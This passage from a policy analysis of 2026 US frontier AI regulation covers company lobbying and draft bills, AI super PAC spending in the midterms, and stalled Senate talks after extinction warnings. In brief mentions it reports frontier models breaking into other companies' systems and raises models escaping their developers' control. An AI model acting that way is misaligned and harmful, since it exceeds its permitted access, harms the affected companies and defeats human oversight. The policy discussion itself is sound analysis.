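Business interests explain much of this. Nvidia's lobbying budget rose from about $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, when export controls were keeping its best chips out of China. Anthropic sells no chips, so limits on them do little harm to its business and hold back Chinese competitors. But business interests don't explain Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium well, since the moratorium would have freed it and other companies from state duties.

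OpenAI's position has changed the most, and Altman's reversal on licences was only part of that change. In March 2025 the company proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws in return. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for mass-casualty harms if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

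In early June, OpenAI published a framework for federal law that included obligations on developers and a stronger CAISI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the framework specified preemption in far more detail than its other parts. The framework left policymakers most of the work of deciding how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would assess the models. If Congress enacted the parts as they became ready, companies would get preemption first, and working assessments might take years to follow.

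Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as the voice of start-ups, but its interests are not only those of small companies, since it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to small technology companies. The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and mostly leave developers alone. Punishment works reasonably well for fraud, where the police can arrest someone and a court can order repayment, but it comes too late for a pandemic, and if a model escapes control there may be nobody obvious to punish.

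Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can run or modify the models. The developers cannot later shut down a model, suspend a user or install a fix on other people's computers, so they object that a law requiring any of these would in effect ban open release of the models it covered. Catastrophic-risk advocates can answer that developers should test a model more carefully before publication because they cannot recall it. Both points seem right, and a bill could reflect them by requiring stricter tests before an open release and dropping duties that nobody could carry out afterwards.

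### Anthropic's draft bill

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly asked for transparency. It supported all three state frontier laws, and when California's took effect it called for a federal version. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that transparency had been a way to gather evidence while the risks were uncertain. He wrote that the risks had now arrived and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation", like that for cars, aircraft and drugs.

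The company published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay, eight days after OpenAI's document. The proposal would require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within fifteen days, according to The Decoder. They would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

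Anthropic (2026) wanted federal law to preempt state law only on narrow matters, such as the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting duties. It said that courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour and that a company that obeyed federal law should still be open to lawsuits under state law. It also said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate."

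On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. The company confirmed this and said the bill represented the proposals in its framework. According to a spokesperson's summary quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme.

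The draft's terms in the table come mostly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's report.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial ties; a system rates and assigns them | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if payment does not depend on the result | Licensed by the under secretary; developers choose and pay them |
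| Warning of imminent danger | Serious incidents within 15 days | Evaluator tells the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment | Evaluator tells the secretary within 72 hours |
| Power to block a model | Yes, for risky models | Only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Only for an "imminent" risk, defined as "present or impending", with similar thresholds |
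| State laws | Narrow preemption | Preempts some state AI laws | Preempts state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act more than the public argument about it suggested, but it differs in two important ways. It only requires evaluators to register, so they have less to lose from a lenient report than if they could lose a licence. It also covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developers' control, while the House texts also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

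Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a stronger one. Hashim cites Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, among the critics. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic said within days that it would revise the text.

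The draft safety bill could make a model harder to stop because of how it sets up the power to block one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the Commerce Department as in effect the only agency that could stop a model under the draft. At present, officials can try any power that seems to fit, as they did with export controls in June. Suppose tests showed that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon over about a year. Under the draft, an official might doubt that the risk was imminent enough to use the new power, and would have no other power to block the model.

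However, several of the same advocates had welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July, even though it also closes off other routes. They may have reacted differently partly because the act defines "imminent" more loosely. Expectations probably mattered more, because advocates had assumed that Anthropic would ask for at least as much as two members of Congress had already proposed.

Some conservatives disliked the draft for other reasons. In the right-wing magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026) presented the casualty threshold as Anthropic's own idea of when AI becomes a catastrophic threat, although three state laws and both House texts already used the same number. The White House adviser David Sacks had been hostile to Anthropic for longer. He had accused the company of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old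 Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read what it wrote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. This is hard to reconcile with the October statement, in which a spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Both accounts may be partly true. Congressional offices do ask companies for wording, and the people who write it may protect the company's interests more carefully than the chief executive does in an essay.

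### How a company shapes a bill

Critics of this kind of work often call it regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and solutions that lawmakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the control of information, seven the companies' status and seven their influence on the media. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

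These numbers measure how many experts thought of each method, not how well it works. The sample is also small, and the interviews predate any frontier bill in Congress as detailed as those of 2026. The events of that year are therefore a useful check.

OpenAI and Anthropic helped set the congressional agenda in 2026. Their frameworks came out on either side of the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, so congressional offices had three detailed plans to compare within about nine days. But a company's plan is not enough to get Congress to act. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out that lawmakers have a history of getting stuck on the details of technology policy, and they did so again that year.

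Companies also have information that congressional staff cannot check. A developer can tell an aide that a test takes three months or that a 72-hour deadline is unworkable, and the aide may have nobody else to ask, because few outsiders have tested an unreleased frontier model. Staff therefore have reason to consult companies but also to distrust what they say. Groups such as AVERI and LawAI can help with audits and legal wording, but they depend on the companies for much of their evidence about models.

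Companies have the most direct influence when they comment on a bill's text. Semafor reported that both frontier labs and advocacy groups gave feedback to Senate staff while Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar worked on their unpublished bill. According to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report, sources said the senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models. This account is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources, but if it is right, one company held up a bill that the Senate majority leader was helping to write. Nothing on record suggests that any advocacy group had as much influence over that text.

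A company can also offer to do voluntarily what a bill would require. Seven companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have made voluntary cooperation the basis of national policy. In September 2026 the White House again favoured a voluntary self-policing programme for frontier developers, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October the White House created a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Voluntary programmes can start at once and adapt quickly, but they give members of Congress a reason to wait. Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments, which Anthropic gave as a reason to put existing practices into law.

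The experts' interview answers were fairly accurate about agenda-setting, advocacy and control of information. Academic capture is harder to link to any clause in the 2026 bills. Campaign money was not among the six most common answers, but it has become more important than that suggests. The experts' list can also make the industry look like a single actor. In the Senate talks, a company's objection delayed a bill, but the objection was partly a request for more disclosure, which is not what most of the experts feared.

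### Do the rules serve the companies?

Critics make two accusations that are hard to reconcile. One is that leading companies want catastrophic-risk rules because the rules would burden their rivals. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The other is that the companies support mild transparency rules to avoid binding ones.

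The accusation about rivals has a sound economic basis. The cost of lawyers, auditors and security staff does not shrink in proportion to a company's size, so rules can burden small firms more heavily. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds limit this effect. The act requires a safety framework and an audit only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, and companies below that level have only light duties. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, it would add at most 1.5% to the AI costs of a company above the threshold.

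The companies' own behaviour is also evidence against the accusation that they seek regulation to hurt rivals. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have put much heavier duties on frontier developers. If such duties mainly hurt rivals, the leading companies should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before harm occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The accusation is more plausible for open models, because a duty to be able to shut a model down would be a small burden for a closed developer but could stop an open one from releasing anything.

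There is better evidence for the accusation that companies prefer transparency to binding standards. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the ones closest to industry practice. In the Senate talks, Anthropic reportedly supported public disclosure and opposed a continuing power to halt models, which is what one would expect if the accusation were true.

Anthropic can point out that its June framework went well beyond transparency by asking for compulsory evaluation and a power to block models. The June export-control order also gave it a reason, unrelated to avoiding standards, to distrust an open-ended power to halt models. A company could sincerely want binding rules and still want a hearing before an official shuts down its product.

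Bill text can help show whether a company wants to burden rivals or avoid binding standards. A company that wanted to burden rivals would ask for low size thresholds, large fixed fees and duties that open developers cannot meet. One that wanted to avoid binding standards would accept audits and reports but resist any consequence for a bad result, let developers choose their own evaluators, and want preemption to start before the federal duties. The June House draft and Anthropic's October draft both fit the second pattern better. In the October draft, the evidence is a high bar for blocking a model and weak control over evaluators, even though the June framework had proposed to assign evaluators.

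The text alone cannot establish why a clause was included, because a sponsor may have added it without a company's request, and a clause that helps a company may also be good policy. Successive drafts with the companies' comments attached would be much better evidence, but congressional offices rarely publish them. Anthropic's promised revision could partly substitute for them. If the company restored assigned evaluators and let the government act on a serious danger before it became imminent, it would be accepting constraints that could cost it money, and it would be much harder to argue that the company only wants transparency.

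## Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Besides lobbying over the text of bills, interest groups use super PACs to influence who is elected to Congress and might sponsor them. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. In 2026, two super PAC networks opposed each other on AI regulation. Leading the Future, funded mainly by OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, wanted a single, light federal framework to replace state laws. Public First, whose parent nonprofit received $40 million from Anthropic, backed candidates who favoured stricter rules.

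### How the money can affect a bill before a vote

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a House member has a 90% chance of re-election. The member guesses that sponsoring a frontier AI bill brings a 20% chance of a hostile super PAC campaign, and that such a campaign would cut the chance of re-election by 15 points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower the member's overall chance of re-election by 3 points, and the bill will probably never get out of committee.

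A super PAC can increase the first number by attacking one sponsor in view of every other member, and the second by keeping a large sum in the bank. It doesn't have to win the race, and it spends nothing on most of the members it deters. If the member in the example decides not to sponsor the bill, there is no vote or withdrawn signature to show it. A rival network can lower the expected cost again by defending sponsors who come under attack.

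The cryptocurrency industry developed this approach with its super PAC, Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. Leading the Future copied the model and shares a strategist with Fairshake.

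### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. These gifts make up nearly all of the $75.1 million the lead committee raised by early December 2026.

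Other sources, including *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), give a total of $125 million. The lower figure fits the committee's own filings better. Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026, about what Andreessen and Horowitz gave that February. The higher figure may include pledges, or money for the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

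Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, mostly through Think Big, which focuses on Democrats, and American Mission, which focuses on Republicans. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed Democrats, and nearly all of it was spent against Alex Bores.

### Public First and Anthropic

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. By shortly before the election, the nonprofit had given the three PACs $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures.

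Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and $20 million more in July. Sledge reports that the company barred the group from spending the money on elections. This condition probably has little effect, because a nonprofit can spend a restricted gift on salaries and issue campaigns and put other donors' money into super PACs. Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) at the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift. If the $80 million figure is right, about three-quarters of the money came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify.

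Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million directly to Public First PAC, a super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million in the second quarter.

The side that wanted stricter rules seems to have spent more overall. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts its spending at $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million for the other side. But the $44.4 million includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that mainly want to make AI industry money a liability for candidates and say less about catastrophe. Citation Needed's later and higher total for Leading the Future would also narrow the gap. The two sides' combined spending is less than 1% of the more than $11 billion that Koltai reports for political advertising in this election.

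### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. Leading the Future chose him as its main target. He warned that the group's spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to Newsday.

Bores also had wealthy supporters. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts spending at $8.15 million against him and $19.26 million for him. Sledge's total for the race is lower, at $21.3 million, because it covers only the two main networks. Public First spent roughly $13 million supporting Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, so the other $6 million or so presumably came from allied groups. A candidate without such allies would have needed more than 2,300 donors giving the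 legal maximum of $3,500 to match Leading the Future's spending.

Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. The first, from Think Big, said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. *The Influence Machine* reports that other Think Big ads accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers.

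One of the two commercials supporting Bores used a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors" and built to destroy him. The other presented him as a champion of the working class. KION reported that at least one Think Big ad attacked his views on AI, but in much of the campaign, each side told Manhattan Democrats that the other belonged to Trump's friends or big business.

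Bores lost the 23 June primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35%. Leading the Future beat its target but did not get a friendlier member of Congress, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Another rival, Jack Schlossberg, had called the act "watered down". Gizmodo noted that the network endorsed neither Lasher nor Schlossberg, possibly because they did not share its views on regulation either.

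It isn't clear that the spending against Bores caused his loss. Lasher was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and outside groups spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. The attacks also made Bores nationally known. He later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

A member of Congress who watched the race could reasonably have concluded either that supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous or that it was not. The candidate who wrote a frontier AI law lost after an $8 million campaign against him, but a co-sponsor of the same law won the seat, and the losing candidate's allies raised more than twice as much as his attackers. The industry lobbyist Adam Kovacevich told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the spending strategies a complete success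 or failure.

### What the advertisements were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah saying that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also used ads that left out AI to support a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, in Texas. In the Los Angeles Times, Wieder quoted AI-funded ads about Trump's praise for one candidate and another candidate's record of standing up to drug companies.

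None of these safety-aligned ads warned of an engineered pandemic or of losing control of AI. When they mentioned AI, as in New York, they attacked the people paying for the other side's ads. Carson has argued that AI policy is part of voters' concern about the cost of living and about whether the economy works for ordinary people or only for technology billionaires (Political Bytes (2026)). Candidates talked more about present harms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) found members of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

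An ad that never mentions AI can still influence Congress, because members know who paid for it and why. But many voters who saw these ads would not have known that AI was the reason for them, so it is hard to treat a win for a Public First candidate as voter support for a law against catastrophic risk.

### Wins and losses

The table shows the main general-election races that Gage lists for each network. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

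| Network and party | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | – | 1 of 1 |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | – | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) | 0 of 3 |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | – | 4 of 4 |
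| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th) | 1 of 5 |

In these races, Public First's candidates won five of nine and Leading the Future's won one of four. A candidate's party predicts the result much better than the network does. The Democrats in the table won all five of their races, and the Republicans won one of eight. The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, and Leading the Future's candidate won. The simplest explanation is that its candidate was the Democrat.

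Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Graham in South Carolina, its largest expenditure on a general-election race. After she lost, Public First spoke of "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the defeat of four Republicans backed by Public First on the same night.

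Leading the Future's record would look far better if safe seats were added. White found that crypto and AI super PACs were "undefeated in races they were always going to win". Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races (about 92%). By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting candidates who lost.

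A group that backs forty candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect 38 wins even if its ads have no effect. Measuring the effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money. Comparing them with candidates the group didn't back doesn't isolate that effect, because groups don't choose races at random. After Trump endorsed Flint, Leading the Future supported him in a primary for a district that Fox News called reliably Republican. Flint became the nominee but lost in November.

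Losses are just as hard to interpret, because Democrats took more than forty House seats from Republicans that year. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed eleven candidates in the general election, counting the Ohio Senate candidate Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him, and all of them lost. Nearly all were Republicans, and Gage warns that nobody can easily separate the effect of the money from the effect of the national swing to Democrats.

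Candidates in a party primary share a party, so party affiliation can't explain who wins, but the primary results were mixed too. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won, according to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the network.

### How much AI mattered in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By mid-November, according to WilmerHale, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. When they take control on 3 January 2027, they will be five votes short of the sixty a contested bill needs in the Senate, or four short if they win the undecided seat.

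The new majority can act sooner through investigations, which need no Republican votes. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) reported that Robert Garcia, who will chair the House oversight committee, put out a two-word statement on election night: "Lawyer up." Hendrix and Jackson's tracker, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the speaker-designate, has promised an investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

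Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. Hashim (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption. WilmerHale called AI "a newly prominent issue" among many factors. Smith wrote in Lawfare that AI was rarely the headline issue but that the election might still be a turning point for the industry. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gave AI a larger role, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

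These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because an issue can be prominent without changing many votes. The best evidence for a large effect is an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone who would have voted Democratic anyway could still call the issue a major factor. To decide an election, an issue has to make people switch parties or bring out voters who would have stayed at home.

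Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, since people were voting only on data centres. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Still, a vote against a data centre may be about electricity bills, water or noise, so it is weak evidence of what the voter thinks of audits for frontier developers.

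Transformer's first judgement therefore seems best supported. Politicians have reasons to go further. Lori Trahan, who had just published her revisions to the FRONTIER Act, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

### Whether any member changed position

There is no well-documented case of a member of Congress changing position on a frontier AI bill because of the spending or the election. The closest is a claim from a LessWrong post, which *The Influence Machine* repeats, that unnamed policy contacts in Washington said members were being advised not to take pro-safety positions after Leading the Future targeted Bores. The account names no member, adviser or bill, though it may be true and describes the effect the network would have wanted.

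The public record gives some evidence against a strong deterrent. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and none of their co-sponsors dropped out. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill the same day. But people who sponsor such bills are probably the least likely to be deterred. Any members who were deterred would have considered signing on and decided against it, and they have no reason to announce that.

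Claims about the effect of the November result are mostly predictions. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less after the losses, and thinks a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first months of 2027, though it would still need Trump's signature. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act outline and Trahan's revisions came out after the election, but Trahan and Don Beyer, who co-wrote the outline, had been pressing House leaders to act on AI since September.

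Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California's legislature, won a House seat and will take office in January. His election gives advocates a committed ally there without their having had to persuade a sitting member. It is hard to say how much Public First contributed to his win, because he ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win.

The super PACs did change their behaviour. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The campaign finance experts and industry observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future may also have been saving money. Gage reports that it finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, and the network says it will be back in 2028. Members who sponsor a frontier bill in 2027 will still have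 to consider whether some of that money could be spent in their own district.

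## Why the September 2026 warnings did not produce a law

Eight weeks before the midterms, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned publicly about human extinction, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI. By the end of September, Senate talks on a safety bill had stalled and the House had not voted on one.

### The warnings and the first reactions

Congress was already uneasy about AI after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems that summer. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked new proposals from both parties to growing fears that developers were losing control of frontier models.

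On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had given up equity to leave Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that some of his former colleagues agreed publicly while still working there. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years. The posts Solender quotes describe the researchers' beliefs and include no new test results.

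By Friday many members wanted to act but disagreed about how. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu promoted his kill-switch bill, while his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Sanders and Casar said they would soon introduce their bill for a pause and a ban. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee.

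Some Democrats were unconvinced. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. ControlAI opens its meetings with this kind of prediction, so it may be damaging its credibility too, though this is only one lawmaker's view.

There was also very little time. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would run past the election.

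### The Senate talks

Three senators were already negotiating a bill. John Thune, the majority leader, decides what reaches the Senate floor. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which would hold the markup. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, could help find the Democratic votes the bill would need. No House bill had sponsors with so much control over its progress. Aides told Roll Call that the text built on an AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar that had cleared committee in the previous Congress.

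*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted a "rocky road" because the negotiators could not agree how far the bill should go.

LaCasse reports that, according to people close to the talks, Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same three senators had been close to a deal in July, before Anthropic's objections held it up, according to the account relayed by Newsquawk. The resignation may have revived the talks or given the senators a public reason to finish them, but the old disagreements remained.

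The senators published no text, so the terms are known only from what aides and lobbyists told reporters. The main term was a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof of those steps.

A duty of care differs from the approach in the state laws. California mostly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. Under a duty of care, the government could argue that the framework itself was inadequate.

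The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $30 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the safeguard saves $10 million on average, and a court might excuse a company for omitting it. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the safeguard saves $100 million on average, and omitting it looks negligent. For loss of control, nobody can estimate the probability to within a percentage point, and experts disagree enormously about the damage. A judge would probably compare the company's precautions with those of other developers, which helps little if they are all careless.

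Enforcement was less settled. On 11 September, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described a role for the federal courts. Three days later, Stan reported that the government would be able to block unsafe models. The two accounts are consistent if the secretary would have to ask a judge for an order, but it is unclear from them who would decide. This was probably one of the harder questions, because Anthropic had objected in July to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models.

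The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The reports do not make clear whether it would have overridden only laws on frontier AI, like California's, or a much wider range, and most of the earlier fights over preemption had been about that difference.

The House might have objected to the duty of care too, since it had omitted a similar duty for social media platforms from its child-safety package.

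### How the terms compared with the advocates' demands

On 16 September, two days after Stan's report, ARI and nineteen other organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum terms for a federal framework. The table compares these terms with the reported draft.

| Subject | Coalition letter | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is safe enough | Government sets binding standards | Developers take "reasonable" steps; the secretary can ask for proof |
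| Outside checks | Compulsory independent evaluations and audits | None reported |
| Stopping a model | Standards must be enforceable; no specific power requested | Government could block unsafe models |
| State laws | States may go further than federal law | Federal law overrides state AI laws |

The draft went further than the letter on stopping a model but fell short of it on outside checks, unless the negotiators had agreed on some that went unreported. The two were closer on standards than they look, because a secretary who kept rejecting companies' proof would in effect be setting a standard. But the companies would make the first proposal, and the letter published by ARI argued that they "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

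The clearest conflict was over state laws. The signatories told senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", which left some room for a trade if the federal standards were strong. But their minimum terms also included a federal floor, so a draft that overrode state laws would not have met them, however strong its other provisions were. If the senators had published their bill, the coalition would probably have had to choose between opposing it and dropping a demand it had just made. There is no sign that the letter itself stopped the talks.

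### The case against acting

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Two days later he told reporters that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-police". He said companies that wanted to slow down should do so, and that they did not need the government to tell them to.

This argument has some force. Several of the people giving the warnings worked for a company that could slow its own research immediately. Developers also know far more about their models than Congress does, and can change a safety practice in days. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so it might want a rule that binds every developer and still refuse to slow down first.

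Johnson also argued that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. That objection applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, but as far as anyone reported, the Senate draft contained no moratorium. Johnson could reasonably worry that a duty of care might slow American companies a little, but that would be much less harmful than losing the edge over China.

President Trump went further on 14 September, writing on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax" and comparing it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He added that China's president had just promised not to stand in AI's way, and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could bankrupt them. But if the rules could bankrupt these companies, their leaders' requests for them suggest real fear. If the rules would instead help the companies, there is reason to suspect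 regulatory capture, but the bankruptcy argument fails.

He also argued that the government already has enough power. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that officials already have "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The events of June partly support him, since the Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw a model without any new law. But a court might not uphold that use of export controls. A system that depends on the president's judgement also offers little protection when a president is wrong, though someone who thinks the danger is a hoax may not see that as a problem.

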